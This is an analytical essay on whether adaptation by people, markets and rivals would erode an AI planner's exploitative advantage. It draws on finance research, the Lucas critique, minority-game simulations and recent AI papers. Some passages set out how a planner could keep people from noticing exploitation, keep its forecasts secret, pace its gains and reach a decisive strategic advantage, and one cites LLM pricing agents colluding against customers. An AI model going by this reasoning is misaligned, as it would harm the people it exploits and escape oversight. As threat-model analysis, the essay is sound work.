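# Whether adaptation by others erodes a strategic AI's advantage

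## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI system that plans can choose its actions by predicting how people, firms and other machines will react. One worry about advanced AI is that such a system could gain a lot of money or power by exploiting regularities in their behavior. The usual reply is that these gains are self-limiting, because the people who lose from a regularity have a reason to change their behavior and competitors have a reason to pursue the same profit, so the regularity fades. Economists, biologists, game theorists and computer-security researchers have studied versions of this process, often without AI in mind.

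Pairs trading is a small example. A trader finds two stocks whose prices have moved together and waits until they drift apart. The trader buys the one that has fallen behind and sells short the one that has run ahead, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If the two prices come together again, the trader profits. Wall Street firms were using the method by the mid-1980s, and hedge funds later adopted it. Do and Faff (2010), in *Does Simple Pairs Trading Still Work?*, applied a simple version of it to US stocks from 1962 to 2009. The top 20 pairs earned an average excess return of 0.86 per cent a month up to 1988, 0.37 per cent from 1989 to 2002, and 0.24 per cent from 2003 to 2009.

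Do and Faff think the drop in profit came only partly from other traders noticing the pattern and competing the profit away. By their estimate, up to 70 per cent of the drop came from greater risk in the trade, such as the risk that two prices drift further apart before they converge, or never converge. A fading profit alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone adapted. They also found that a trader could recover some of the profit by pairing stocks that were in the same narrow industry and whose prices had often crossed. For bank stocks, these refinements added 0.22 percentage points a month.

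### Fixed rules and rules that change

In many models of complex systems, the parts follow fixed or slowly changing rules, such as drivers taking the shortest route or investors buying whatever has recently gone up. In such a world, an actor who learned the rules could predict the result of each possible action and choose the best one. Manheim (2019) gives a real example in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Some electricity markets use a linear optimisation program, whose criteria are publicly known, to set prices and determine producers' instructions. A company that owns power lines or power plants can time its maintenance so that the program sets prices in its favour. Enron did this, legally by Manheim's account, and could do so because it was planning around a known procedure.

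The reply is that people and firms change their rules once somebody exploits them. In poker, Manheim's other main example, a good player has to model the other players' decisions as well as the cards, while those players do the same and may bet to mislead. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) formalizes the reply: exploiting a past regularity more heavily can end it sooner, because it gives others a stronger incentive to change strategy or leave.

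Each description fits some cases. The pricing program behaves the same way until a person rewrites it, while a poker opponent may change between hands. So the disagreement is about who changes, how quickly, and whether the change hurts the exploiter at all. A few terms help separate these questions.

A planner is an actor, here usually an AI, that chooses actions by predicting how others will respond over time. An edge is a specific regularity in others' behaviour that an actor can profit from. Suppose a planner plays rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The opponent's overuse of rock is an edge. If the planner always plays paper, it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. The exploitation advantage is the gain an actor makes from its edges beyond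 what it would get if others responded fully to it. Against an opponent who responded fully, the planner could average no more than zero, so its exploitation advantage is the whole 25 cents.

Co-adaptation is change in the behaviour of several actors in response to one another, and counter-adaptation is co-adaptation that reduces the exploiter's gain. Co-adaptation can also increase that gain, though the reply often equates co-adaptation with counter-adaptation. If the opponent notices the losses and counter-adapts by mixing the three moves evenly, the planner's gain drops to zero. The opponent could instead start to play, each round, whatever would have beaten the planner's previous move. The opponent would then be adapting constantly, but the planner would know every move in advance and win a dollar a round, four times what it won before.

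Trained AI agents can fall into the same trap. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents that work out how to respond to a partner from the play they have seen so far. In one experiment it reports, a new agent trained against one of these agents learned to exploit that agent's tendency to adapt, pushing it into unfair cooperation.

### The Lucas critique

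Economists faced the problem of changing rules in the 1970s, after governments had begun to rely on large statistical models to compare policies. Such a model describes how the economy moves from one period to the next, given the government's policy, random shocks and parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, the modeller changes the policy but keeps the parameters fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that the parameters summarise decisions that households and firms made based on the policy they expected. If the policy changes, they will decide differently, and the old parameters will no longer describe their behaviour. This objection is known as the Lucas critique. Lucas writes the parameters as θ(λ) instead of θ, where λ is the government's policy rule.

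His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. Some economists read the curve as a menu from which a government could buy more output with more inflation. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises, it may be that this product has become dearer relative to others, which is a reason to produce more, or that all prices have gone up, which is not. Sellers split the difference, and the result is

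output = normal output + θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to what they take to be a better relative price, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they put down to their own market. While average inflation stays steady, a statistician who plots output against inflation sees a reliable upward slope. Now let the government raise average inflation from 2 to 6 per cent. As long as sellers expect 2, output runs above normal by θβ times four points. Once they expect 6, the gain is zero and the inflation remains.

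The slope can also shrink if a government relies on surprise inflation. In the model, θ equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances start out equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and each point of surprise inflation raises output by half as much as before.

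This is the economists' version of the reply to the AI planner, and people who cite it that way tend to leave out how much Lucas conceded. He expected adaptation to be slow in most cases, though an openly temporary tax surcharge would change spending habits at once. He also granted that Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his day, though they failed on the adverse shift that followed. He wrote that a policy with no announced pattern becomes known only gradually, and then perhaps mostly as extra noise. He did not object to short-term forecasters, who did well by refitting their models as the parameters drifted. An AI planner that keeps refitting its model of other people could also forecast well in the short term.

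Under the Lucas critique, people's responses can also help the policymaker. Lucas looked at a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. If firms instead expect it to come and go, off for five years on average and then on for one, they have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that the credit's effect would then be roughly 4.5 times as large as under the earlier assumption. The critique is theory with worked examples. It shows that a planner cannot count on old regularities to hold, but it does not measure how long they last.

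### Three claims about decay

"Adaptation will erode the advantage" can mean that each edge decays, so that a regularity becomes less useful the longer an actor exploits it. It can mean that the actor's total advantage from exploitation decays, even counting the new edges it finds. Or it can mean that the actor cannot win before the decay sets in. People arguing about AI often switch between these claims, but evidence that single edges decay does not establish the other two.

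An invented example shows why. A planner trades against one rival firm, and whatever the planner gains, the rival loses. Each edge brings in $100,000 a month at first. Its half-life, the time it takes for that gain to fall by half, is six months. Over its life, one edge is worth about $866,000, which is the starting gain times the half-life, divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the planner finds one new edge every month, its monthly income passes $600,000 within a year and levels off near $866,000. The total advantage then holds steady even though every edge decays, because new edges make up for what the old ones lose. A rival that started with reserves of $5 million would be bankrupt after about a year.

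If the planner has only one edge and gains no new ones, its total advantage decays along with that edge. A rival with $500,000 in reserve still runs out of money in the eighth month, when the edge has about two fifths of its original strength. A rival with $900,000 survives indefinitely, because the edge will never yield that much in total.

To tell whether the planner's total advantage decays, somebody would have to measure how fast it finds edges and how fast they fade. If the half-life of an edge halves, the planner must find edges twice as fast to keep the total constant. To tell whether the planner can win in time, they would have to compare how much it can take before the response arrives with how much the other side can lose without being defeated. In the extreme case, the planner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition combined.

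The example is generous to the planner in at least two ways. It assumes that the supply of edges never runs out and that each edge fades separately. A rival who has lost money ten times may instead stop trading with the planner altogether, which would close every edge at once. But an edge can have a long half-life even when everybody knows about it. *The January Effect*, a study of a year-end disturbance in the prices of small stocks, found it still strong 17 years after its discovery, though Marquering, Nisser and Valla (2006), in *Disappearing anomalies*, found strong evidence that it had since disappeared.

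### Four kinds of response

How an edge ends depends on who acts. Rivals may imitate the exploiter and take part of its profit, but this does not necessarily help the victim. If ten thieves learn of the same weak lock, each gets less and the owner is robbed sooner. In markets, competition between exploiters does help the sellers of an underpriced stock, because traders competing to buy it push its price up.

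Those who are exploited may resist by refusing the bargain, retaliating, going elsewhere or, if they are living things, evolving a defence over generations. To do any of this they have to survive the losses. People also have to notice that something is wrong, and a careful planner may be able to keep them from noticing for a while.

Repair removes a particular weakness, as when a software company patches a bug or a developer retrains a program that loses to a known trick. The weak system need not learn anything on its own, and one repair can protect every copy that receives it. Finally, a regulator, a legislature or the operator of a market may change the rules, which can remove a whole class of advantages. When Enron exploited the electricity market, for example, the pricing program could not block the manoeuvre, so if the practice was legal, somebody with authority over the market had to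 change the program's criteria or forbid the manoeuvre.

Several responses can happen at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them eroded an advantage. When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, funds that track the index have to buy its shares, and a trader who buys first can sell to them at a higher price. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon (2025) found that the abnormal return on joining fell from an average of 7.4 per cent in the 1990s to less than 1 per cent over the past decade, even as the share of money tracking the index grew. In an earlier version of the study, Greenwood and Sammon (2022) examined several possible causes. Imitators may have bought ahead of the announcements, though the evidence for this is mixed and the exact choice of company remains hard to predict. Other institutions now seem to stand ready to sell to the funds.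 And more than 80 per cent of the companies that join, up from about 40 per cent in the 1990s, move up from an index of mid-sized firms, so funds tracking that index must sell the shares when S&P 500 funds must buy them. Greenwood and Sammon speculate that the committee that picks the companies may have favoured such moves to avoid jumps in price.

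## How exploitation can provoke the response that weakens it

An advantage can fade for reasons unrelated to whoever exploited it. A stronger claim is that exploiting the advantage causes it to fade. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* states this claim formally. Rakshit Trivedi, Natasha Jaques and three colleagues published the position paper at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They call an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of data that does not react to the system.

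Trivedi and colleagues write about cooperation and deployment, not AI takeover. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on one of several possible stable arrangements, preferably a good one. In their opening example, three AI reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Each system does what its owner built it to do, and the owners of the reservation systems may still be making money. Trivedi and colleagues do not ask whether exploitation benefits the exploiter, though their mathematics bears on that question.

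### Returns on past data and returns in use

The argument compares two returns from the same policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. J_train is the total reward the policy would earn if everyone kept behaving as they did in the historical data. J_deploy is the total it earns once other people, firms and machines have responded to it.

Let θ stand for the settings of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J_train is the direction in which a change to θ raises J_train fastest, and it is the direction in which ordinary training moves. The policy is self-undermining at θ if

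∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

The product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. In that case, a small step that improves the policy on historical data makes it worse in use.

In Proposition A.4, Trivedi and colleagues give four assumptions under which this happens. First, other actors choose their best response to the policy. Second, their response changes smoothly as θ changes, which rules out, for example, a boycott that starts all at once. Third, the policy exploits regularities that last only while others keep behaving the same way, so if nobody else adapted, a change that raised J_train would raise J_deploy too. Fourth, the exploiter's return falls when others adapt.

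The proof uses the chain rule from calculus. Treat θ as a single number, with higher values meaning heavier exploitation, and write π_j for the behaviour of another actor j. Then

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j × dπ_j/dθ)

Here ∂J_deploy/∂θ is the direct gain from raising θ while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, which we assume is positive. The sum is the total effect of other actors' responses. Each term multiplies the effect on the exploiter of a change in actor j's behaviour by how much that behaviour changes as θ rises. Since adaptation harms the exploiter, the sum is negative. If others respond strongly enough, it outweighs the direct gain, and J_deploy falls while J_train is still rising.

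The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. In the proposition, "sufficiently aggressive" exploitation means exploitation at a point where others respond very strongly to a further push. As formally stated, the assumption about harm covers only how a change in others' behaviour affects the exploiter's return, so the proof also needs their behaviour to change in the direction that lowers it. An equally strong response in the opposite direction would raise the return.

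The proposition does not include time either. Trivedi and colleagues write that heavier exploitation makes others adapt faster, but their proof compares returns after everyone has responded, so it doesn't show how long an advantage lasts. They also expect more capable systems to provoke stronger responses. That is plausible for a system that always exploits others as much as it can, but a more capable planner might also be better at choosing when to hold back.

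### How hard a planner should push

Suppose a planner has found a regularity that earned a = $10 a trade in the past. When it trades on the regularity, other people change their behaviour, and each additional daily trade cuts the profit on every trade by b = $0.01. If the planner makes θ trades a day, the historical data imply a daily return of aθ, but the actual return is θ(a − bθ).

| Trades a day | Profit predicted from past data | Actual profit |
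|---|---|---|
| 250 | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| 500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 750 | $7,500 | $1,875 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1,200 | $12,000 | −$2,400 |

The predicted profit rises with every trade, so a planner that trusted the prediction would keep adding trades until it lost money. The actual profit changes by a − 2bθ for each extra trade. The new trade itself earns a − bθ, and the remaining −bθ is the loss the extra response causes on the planner's existing trades. The two cancel at θ = a/2b, or 500 trades. Beyond that point the policy is self-undermining in the sense defined.

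At 500 trades, though, the planner still makes $2,500 a day, or a²/4b in general. That is half of what it would have expected from the data at that volume. The planner could find this peak without modeling how other people respond, by adding trades until its total profit stopped growing. If people respond twice as strongly, so that each added trade lowers the profit per trade by two cents, the planner does best with 250 trades, which make $1,250. A stronger response therefore reduces both the number of trades the planner should make and its profit, but doesn't eliminate the profit.

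Some responses would do more damage than the one in the example, where people barely react if the planner makes few trades. If people refused to deal with anyone they caught exploiting them, one trade could hurt the planner as much as a thousand trades. Or people might keep learning while the planner stayed at 500 trades a day, so that the $10 itself shrank from month to month. Either response could end the planner's advantage, but neither follows from the proposition.

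Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, finds a similar limit for a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources that humans produce. In one version of his model, people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival. Even then, a patient enough AI does not take everything, because people produce less when they lose more, which leaves less to take later. Thompson borrows this argument from economists' accounts of autocrats who tax their subjects for years, whereas a passing bandit would rob them once. He offers it as a reason for optimism, since humanity survives. But people's response only reduces how much is taken, and the AI keeps taking as long as there is something left.

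### When adaptation helps the exploiter

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that adaptation by others hurts the exploiter. Trivedi and colleagues describe three channels of adaptation: people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other AI systems retrain or learn. Not all of their examples fit that assumption.

Most examples in the behavioural channel concern skills that people lose. Dahmani and Bohbot, whom Trivedi and colleagues cite, found that people who habitually navigate by GPS form weaker mental maps. As their skills fade, they depend on GPS more, which leaves them fewer chances to practise. Galletta and colleagues found that writers pay less attention to spelling when a spell-checker is available. Arnold and colleagues found that predictive text draws writers towards the phrases it suggests and makes their vocabulary less varied.

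Trivedi and colleagues call this the empirical signature of the self-undermining property. Their claim is plausible for joint performance. In another of their scenarios, radiologists who rely on an AI lose the skill to catch the errors it misses, so the hospital's diagnoses could get worse. But their proposition is about the return to whoever deployed the system, and a company that sells navigation does not obviously lose when its customers forget how to read a map. It may gain, because they find it harder to leave. Predictive text also makes people easier to predict, whereas the reply to the AI planner depends on people becoming harder to predict.

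Suppose that in the trading example each unit of use makes people more dependent and adds a cent to the return on every unit, instead of taking a cent away. Heavier use then earns more than the historical data predict. At θ = 500 the prediction is still $5,000, but the actual return is 500 × ($10 + $5), or $7,500.

When people adapt to an institution's methods, the institution can gain or lose. Some car insurers now set premiums by monitoring signals such as mileage, speed and braking, and drivers who know this may drive differently. If they become safer, the insurer gains by paying fewer claims. If they only learn to do what the monitor rewards, the insurer has priced their risk wrongly. Tax authorities that use algorithms to pick returns for audit face more hostile adaptation, since taxpayers and their advisers adjust what they file and the authorities then revise their selection rules.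 Trivedi and colleagues note that institutions usually respond more slowly than people or algorithms, though the new rules last longer.

Algorithms provide the clearest examples of both kinds. For decades, spammers have exploited search engines' ranking methods, the engines have changed them, and the spammers have worked out the new ones. Each side's adaptation hurts the other. Pricing algorithms can have the opposite effect. Fish and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. This was co-adaptation without counter-adaptation, at least among the sellers, because each seller's system adapted to the others and all the sellers gained at their customers' expense.

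These cases differ in whether the two sides' interests are opposed. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, a response that helps the responder must hurt the exploiter, so the assumption holds. It need not hold between a company and its users, or between firms that would all like higher prices. Even when interests are fully opposed, it holds only for responses that help the responder. A planner can sometimes steer opponents who adapt by simple learning rules into worse play, as a later section explains.

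### Why not predict the response?

An obvious objection to the claim that exploitation undermines itself is that a good enough planner would include other people's reactions in its plan. In the trading example, it would learn the value of b and stop at 500. Trivedi and colleagues reply that prediction has three limits, which they call novelty, reflexivity and combinatorial explosion.

The problem of novelty is that no historical data can show how people behave once a new kind of system operates at scale and they know about it. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, helps explain why more intelligence might not solve this. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve its own intelligence until it had a decisive strategic advantage. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a system updates its belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

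P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A system can compute this more accurately until the calculation is perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting belief P(H) by thought alone, because any good reason to change it would have to come from data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which has no upper bound but has to come from the world.

Suppose a planner thinks customers are equally likely to desert a firm that exploits them in some new way or to grumble and pay. If no firm has tried this, the past data are equally likely under both hypotheses, so updating on them leaves the odds even, no matter how much computing power the planner has.

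A small trial would help the planner learn which kind of customers it has. Suppose the deserting kind would leave in 80 per cent of trials and the grumbling kind in 10 per cent. If the planner tries its scheme in one town and the customers stay, the probability that they are the deserting kind falls from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. It is strongest against a system that tries to improve without interacting with the world, whereas a deployed planner collects data whenever somebody responds to it.

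Trials can mislead, though. People may tolerate a scheme in one town but revolt when it goes national, or they may learn of the scheme from the trial and be on guard. Trivedi and colleagues point to social thresholds, where small differences tip a whole population from one pattern to another. If customers leave only once enough of their friends have left, a planner that raises θ step by step may see a healthy profit at every step until the last. The planner therefore can't always measure b safely.

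Reflexivity means that a prediction can change what it predicts. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may bring out supporters of the other. People who expect an AI to predict them may also act differently as a result. But this protects them only if they know or guess something about what the planner expects, and a planner can keep its forecasts secret. A planner can also use reflexivity to its own advantage. Trivedi and colleagues mention "meme stock" companies that issued new shares while excited investors were overpaying for them.

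*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) shows how much depends on who can see whose strategy. It proves that no AI can be superhuman in every game if the human can read the AI's strategy at any time, responds to it optimally, and is free to act in ways the AI cannot predict. Superhuman here means that the AI never does worse than a human opponent and never plays below the human average. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The total payoff grows each time somebody continues, but whoever continues risks that the other will stop next and come out ahead. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that a player should stop at once, but in experiments with long versions, most people continue for a while and earn more. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore score below average, while one that continued often enough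 to avoid this would do worse than a human who had read its strategy.

Ismail adds that the result fails if any of the three conditions is dropped. For a planner in a market, all three are doubtful, and the first may be reversed. A planner that keeps its strategy secret while collecting records of how people behave is closer to the human's position in the proof.

Combinatorial explosion is a problem because a planner would have to model huge numbers of people, firms and algorithms, each with its own beliefs and goals. The usual shortcut is to treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, which repeats the original mistake. One reply is that the planner often needs to know only the combined effect. The trader in the example needs to know that one more trade costs a cent on each of the others, but not who caused the fall. This works less well if the response depends on a few particular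 actors, such as a regulator who might open an investigation.

Trivedi and colleagues also question whether larger models will close these gaps. They point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, and to epidemics, where people change their behaviour in response to the forecasts. They add that a planner who models an opponent's model of the planner has to stop the regress somewhere. Both points are fair, but a planner may not need to forecast far ahead or follow the regress to the end. Lucas accepted that forecasters could do well in the short term by refitting their models, and someone who reasons two steps ahead can profit from people who reason one step ahead.

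Their evidence from language models is weaker for this purpose. They cite Akata and colleagues, who found that the models retaliate unforgivingly and fail to coordinate in repeated games. That study tested models of GPT-4's generation, and it mostly shows that they have trouble cooperating, which doesn't mean they have trouble making a profit.

Trivedi and colleagues also reply that even a perfect forecaster would lack legitimacy in an open society, where people must be able to contest decisions that affect them. This limits what a society should accept, but it stops a planner only if people act on it by resisting, finding ways around the system or withdrawing from it. A planner could try to predict those responses too.

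### The minority game

In a real market, it is hard to tell whether better predictors keep their advantage, because everybody adapts at once and nobody can see how the others decide. In 1997, Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* introduced a simple game in which a researcher can see everything. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B without consulting one another, and those on the less crowded side win a point. No method of picking the winning side can work for everybody, because if every player used it, they would all be on the crowded side.

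After each round the players learn only which side won. A player who remembers the last M rounds can distinguish 2^M histories, and a strategy is a table that gives a choice for each one. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight histories and 256 possible tables. Each player holds a few tables drawn at random, tracks how often each would have won, and plays the one with the best record. The players keep adapting, but only by switching among the tables they hold.

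A player does not beat such opponents by always making the same choice. If a group of players always chooses A, hoping to win half the time, the others find that they win less often on A and adjust, and the group's apparent advantage disappears. Challet and Zhang compare this to arbitrage in finance. The average gain across all players stays below half a point a round because the winners are always a minority.

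Challet and Zhang put 1,001 players into the same game, each with five tables and a memory of one to ten rounds. As a group, players with longer memories won more often, and the gap between the best and worst of them was smaller. The benefit levelled off at about six rounds, which Challet and Zhang attributed to the simplicity of the game. The players with longer memories therefore kept an advantage over a long run, although their opponents never stopped adapting.

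But those opponents could not acquire longer memories. In another experiment, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a near-copy of the best, whose memory was occasionally one round longer or shorter. The average memory started at two rounds, rose, and then levelled off. They describe this as an arms race and invoke the Red Queen, since every player has to keep improving to survive.

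Li, Riolo and Savit, in *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, found that more memory does not always win. They ran about 140 experiments with 101 to 801 players and memories of one to 16 rounds. After every 20,000 rounds they took the poorest players, at least a tenth of the total, and gave half of them new tables, which could have a different memory length. In the runs they show with 401 players, those with a memory of about six rounds earned most at the start, much as in the earlier work. After many generations, players with short memories were the richest, and wealth dropped sharply above a memory of six or seven rounds. Players with memories longer than that earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random.

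Li and colleagues call this being "too clever by half". Their explanation is that players coordinate best when they distinguish about a third as many histories as there are players, and no longer coordinate well when they distinguish many more. They accept Challet and Zhang's simulations but think the conclusion about memory was too general. *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* reports, from extensive simulations, that the game's distinctive features do not depend on the players' memory at all. It is therefore risky to equate longer memory with better understanding of the opponents. The more useful finding for the AI planner is that an advantage that survived while opponents merely switched among old strategies disappeared once the losers could replace those strategies.

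Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, have since tested language models in a game of this kind. Groups of three or four models decided repeatedly whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The better choice was to request the resource unless it was going to be overloaded. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, against 53.8 per cent for smaller ones. Agents choosing at random, with the odds matched to capacity, would have done so in 26 to 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson think that the models reasoned alike from the same history and so made the same choices. They did not control for all the differences between runs, and an overload rate measures how a group did, not whether a stronger model could exploit weaker ones.

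*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports individual results for seven very small language models. When the resource could serve only one of them, it was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and the agents that acted on their model's forecast of demand won 84.2 per cent of the time. That win rate is weak evidence that prediction helps against adapting rivals, because holding back wins whenever there is an overload. An agent that never requested the resource could have done about as well without a forecast, provided the others behaved as before.

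## How a published edge is competed away

In a stock market, an edge can fade even if the people on the losing side never notice it, because other traders who want the same profit move the price with their purchases. Economists call this arbitrage. Strictly, the word means buying something in one place and selling it for more in another, without risk, but researchers who study stock markets use it for any trade against a price that looks wrong.

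Suppose a share is worth $21 but sells for $20 because most investors have overlooked something in the company's accounts. Every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent, and trading costs ten cents a share. A planner spots the mistake and has enough money for 40,000 shares. It pays $20.20 on average and pushes the price to $20.40. When the price later rises to $21, the planner will make 70 cents a share, or $28,000. A hedge fund that has found the same mistake buys the next 30,000 shares at an average of $20.55 and will make $10,500. A bank then buys 20,000 at an average of $20.80 and will make $2,000. The price is now $20.90, and nobody can profit by buying more, because the remaining gain of ten cents a share would only cover the trading cost.

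The next time the market makes this kind of mistake, all three are watching for it. If they buy at the same pace until the price reaches $20.90, each gets 30,000 shares and makes $13,500, so the planner earns less than half of what it made before. Investors who sell in the meantime get up to 90 cents a share more than if nobody had found the mistake, even if they don't know why.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

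McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of US stock returns from 80 academic studies to see how far this happens. A predictor is a fact about a company that investors can know in one month and that tends to precede a higher or lower return on its shares. One example is momentum, a strong recent rise in the share price. For each predictor, they ranked the stocks every month and calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth and selling short the least promising fifth.

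A predictor could have worked in the original study for several reasons. Researchers who test enough candidates will find some that fit past data by luck. The return may also be a reward for bearing risk, in which case investors who read the study have no reason to trade differently and the return should last. Or investors may have been getting the price wrong, in which case readers of the study can trade against the error.

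To separate these explanations, McLean and Pontiff divided each predictor's history into the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. The gap averaged 56 months, and the data after publication covered 13 years. If a predictor's success was due to luck, its return should drop as soon as the original data end. A further drop after publication suggests that readers were trading on the predictor.

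Returns were 26 per cent lower in the gap before publication and 58 per cent lower after publication than in the original study's period, when they averaged 0.582 per cent a month. Before trading costs, an investor with $1 million in the promising stocks and $1 million sold short in the others would have made $5,820 a month in the original period, about $4,300 in the gap and about $2,450 after publication.

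McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the mispricing from the research. They treat it as a lower bound on those investors' effect, because some traders hear about a study before it appears in a journal, and their trades would already have reduced returns before publication. If the whole 26 per cent drop was luck, the true edge was 0.74 per cent a month and traders removed 43 per cent of it; if none of it was luck, the true edge was 1.00 per cent and traders removed 58 per cent. McLean and Pontiff could statistically reject both the hypothesis that publication changed nothing and the hypothesis that the average edge fell to zero.

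The larger a predictor's edge, the more it lost after publication. On McLean and Pontiff's straight-line estimate, a predictor that had earned 0.4 per cent a month lost about 0.22 percentage points, and one that had earned 1 per cent lost about 0.55. Each lost a little over half, so the larger edge remained larger. Traders may have put more money into the more profitable strategies, or the highest returns may have owed more to luck.

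The average return fell unevenly after publication, so these figures do not give a simple half-life. For the first two years, it stayed about where it had been just before publication. It fell below half its original level in the third and fourth years and recovered somewhat in the fifth. A return with a constant half-life would have kept shrinking, but the average for all later years, about 0.24 per cent a month, was higher than in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that the yearly estimates are imprecise, and they know of no theory of how long the decay should take.

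As with pairs trading, a fall in profit does not prove that other traders caused it, so McLean and Pontiff looked for other evidence of their activity. After publication, trading volume in the affected stocks rose by 18.7 per cent. Short sellers also concentrated more on the stocks that the research identified as overpriced. The proportion of shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for these stocks than for the underpriced ones before publication, and about 0.46 points higher afterwards. McLean and Pontiff adjusted the volume figure for general changes over time but not the short-selling figure, so publication may not explain all of the second increase.

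Publication also changed which strategies' returns moved together. Before publication, a strategy's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished strategies and were unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, the reverse was true. This would make sense if the same funds were moving money in and out of all the published strategies.

McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, because cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds could have lowered returns on every strategy, published or not. Returns were still 53 per cent lower after publication.

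### Costs and risks that hold traders back

In the example above, traders stopped buying at $20.90 because trading cost ten cents a share. If the company were small and its shares rarely changed hands, trading might cost 60 cents. Buying would then stop at $20.40, and more than half of the mispricing would remain.

Risk also holds traders back. A trader who buys an underpriced airline can sell another airline short as protection against bad news for the whole industry, but not against a fire in this company's hangar. Economists call a danger specific to one company idiosyncratic risk. In many economic models, a cautious trader follows the rule

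shares bought = expected profit per share / (risk aversion × variance of profit per share)

If the variance doubles, the trader buys half as many shares and so does less to correct the price. Shleifer and Vishny described a further problem in 1997. Fund managers trade with other people's money, and if a mispricing gets worse before it gets better, clients may withdraw and force the managers to sell at a loss.

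Consistent with this account, McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication were higher for strategies that relied on stocks that were expensive or risky to trade. The difference was statistically significant for five of their six measures, and idiosyncratic risk mattered most. However, they were measuring how much return remained, not how far it had fallen. Several of these strategies had also earned more before publication, perhaps because some traders were already exploiting the strategies that were cheaper to trade.

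### Markets outside the United States

If publication alone eroded an edge, it should do so wherever people can read the journals. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested this with 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. Their results for the United States were similar to McLean and Pontiff's: returns were 38 per cent lower between the end of the original studies' samples and publication, and 62 per cent lower after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall after publication. The table gives average monthly returns with stocks weighted equally. The ranges for other markets cover several ways of grouping the countries.

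| Market | Original study's period | Gap before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.74% | 0.47% | 0.29% |
| Other markets | 0.37–0.48% | 0.44–0.60% | 0.42–0.56% |

Jacobs and Müller think that barriers to investment explain part of the difference. When they looked only at large companies, and at predictors that had been about equally profitable in the United States and in other major economies, returns fell after publication by 76 to 82 per cent in the United States and by 25 to 38 per cent abroad. Most of their estimates for other countries in this kind of comparison were too imprecise to show that returns fell.

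In a 2017 draft, Jacobs and Müller suggested other barriers, including the cost of selling short, currency risk and the small number of stocks in many markets, which makes it harder to spread risk. They also checked whether a strategy's returns in the United States and abroad moved more closely together after publication, as they might if global funds were trading it everywhere. The returns did, but so did those of stocks that the strategy would neither buy nor sell, by about the same amount, so there was little sign that traders had taken the published strategies abroad.

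An edge may persist for years after other people learn about it, because trading on it also takes money, legal access and a tolerance for risk. This seriously limits the argument that adaptation by others would erode an AI planner's advantage. A planner that could overcome these barriers more easily than human traders might still profit from published research.

### How much of the fall traders caused

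Jacobs and Müller attribute more of the American decline to arbitrage than McLean and Pontiff do. They looked at returns in other major markets after the original studies' data ended, so the original researchers could not have searched those returns for lucky patterns. The returns were about two thirds as large as the US returns in the original period. If luck had produced most of the original findings, the returns abroad should have been smaller.

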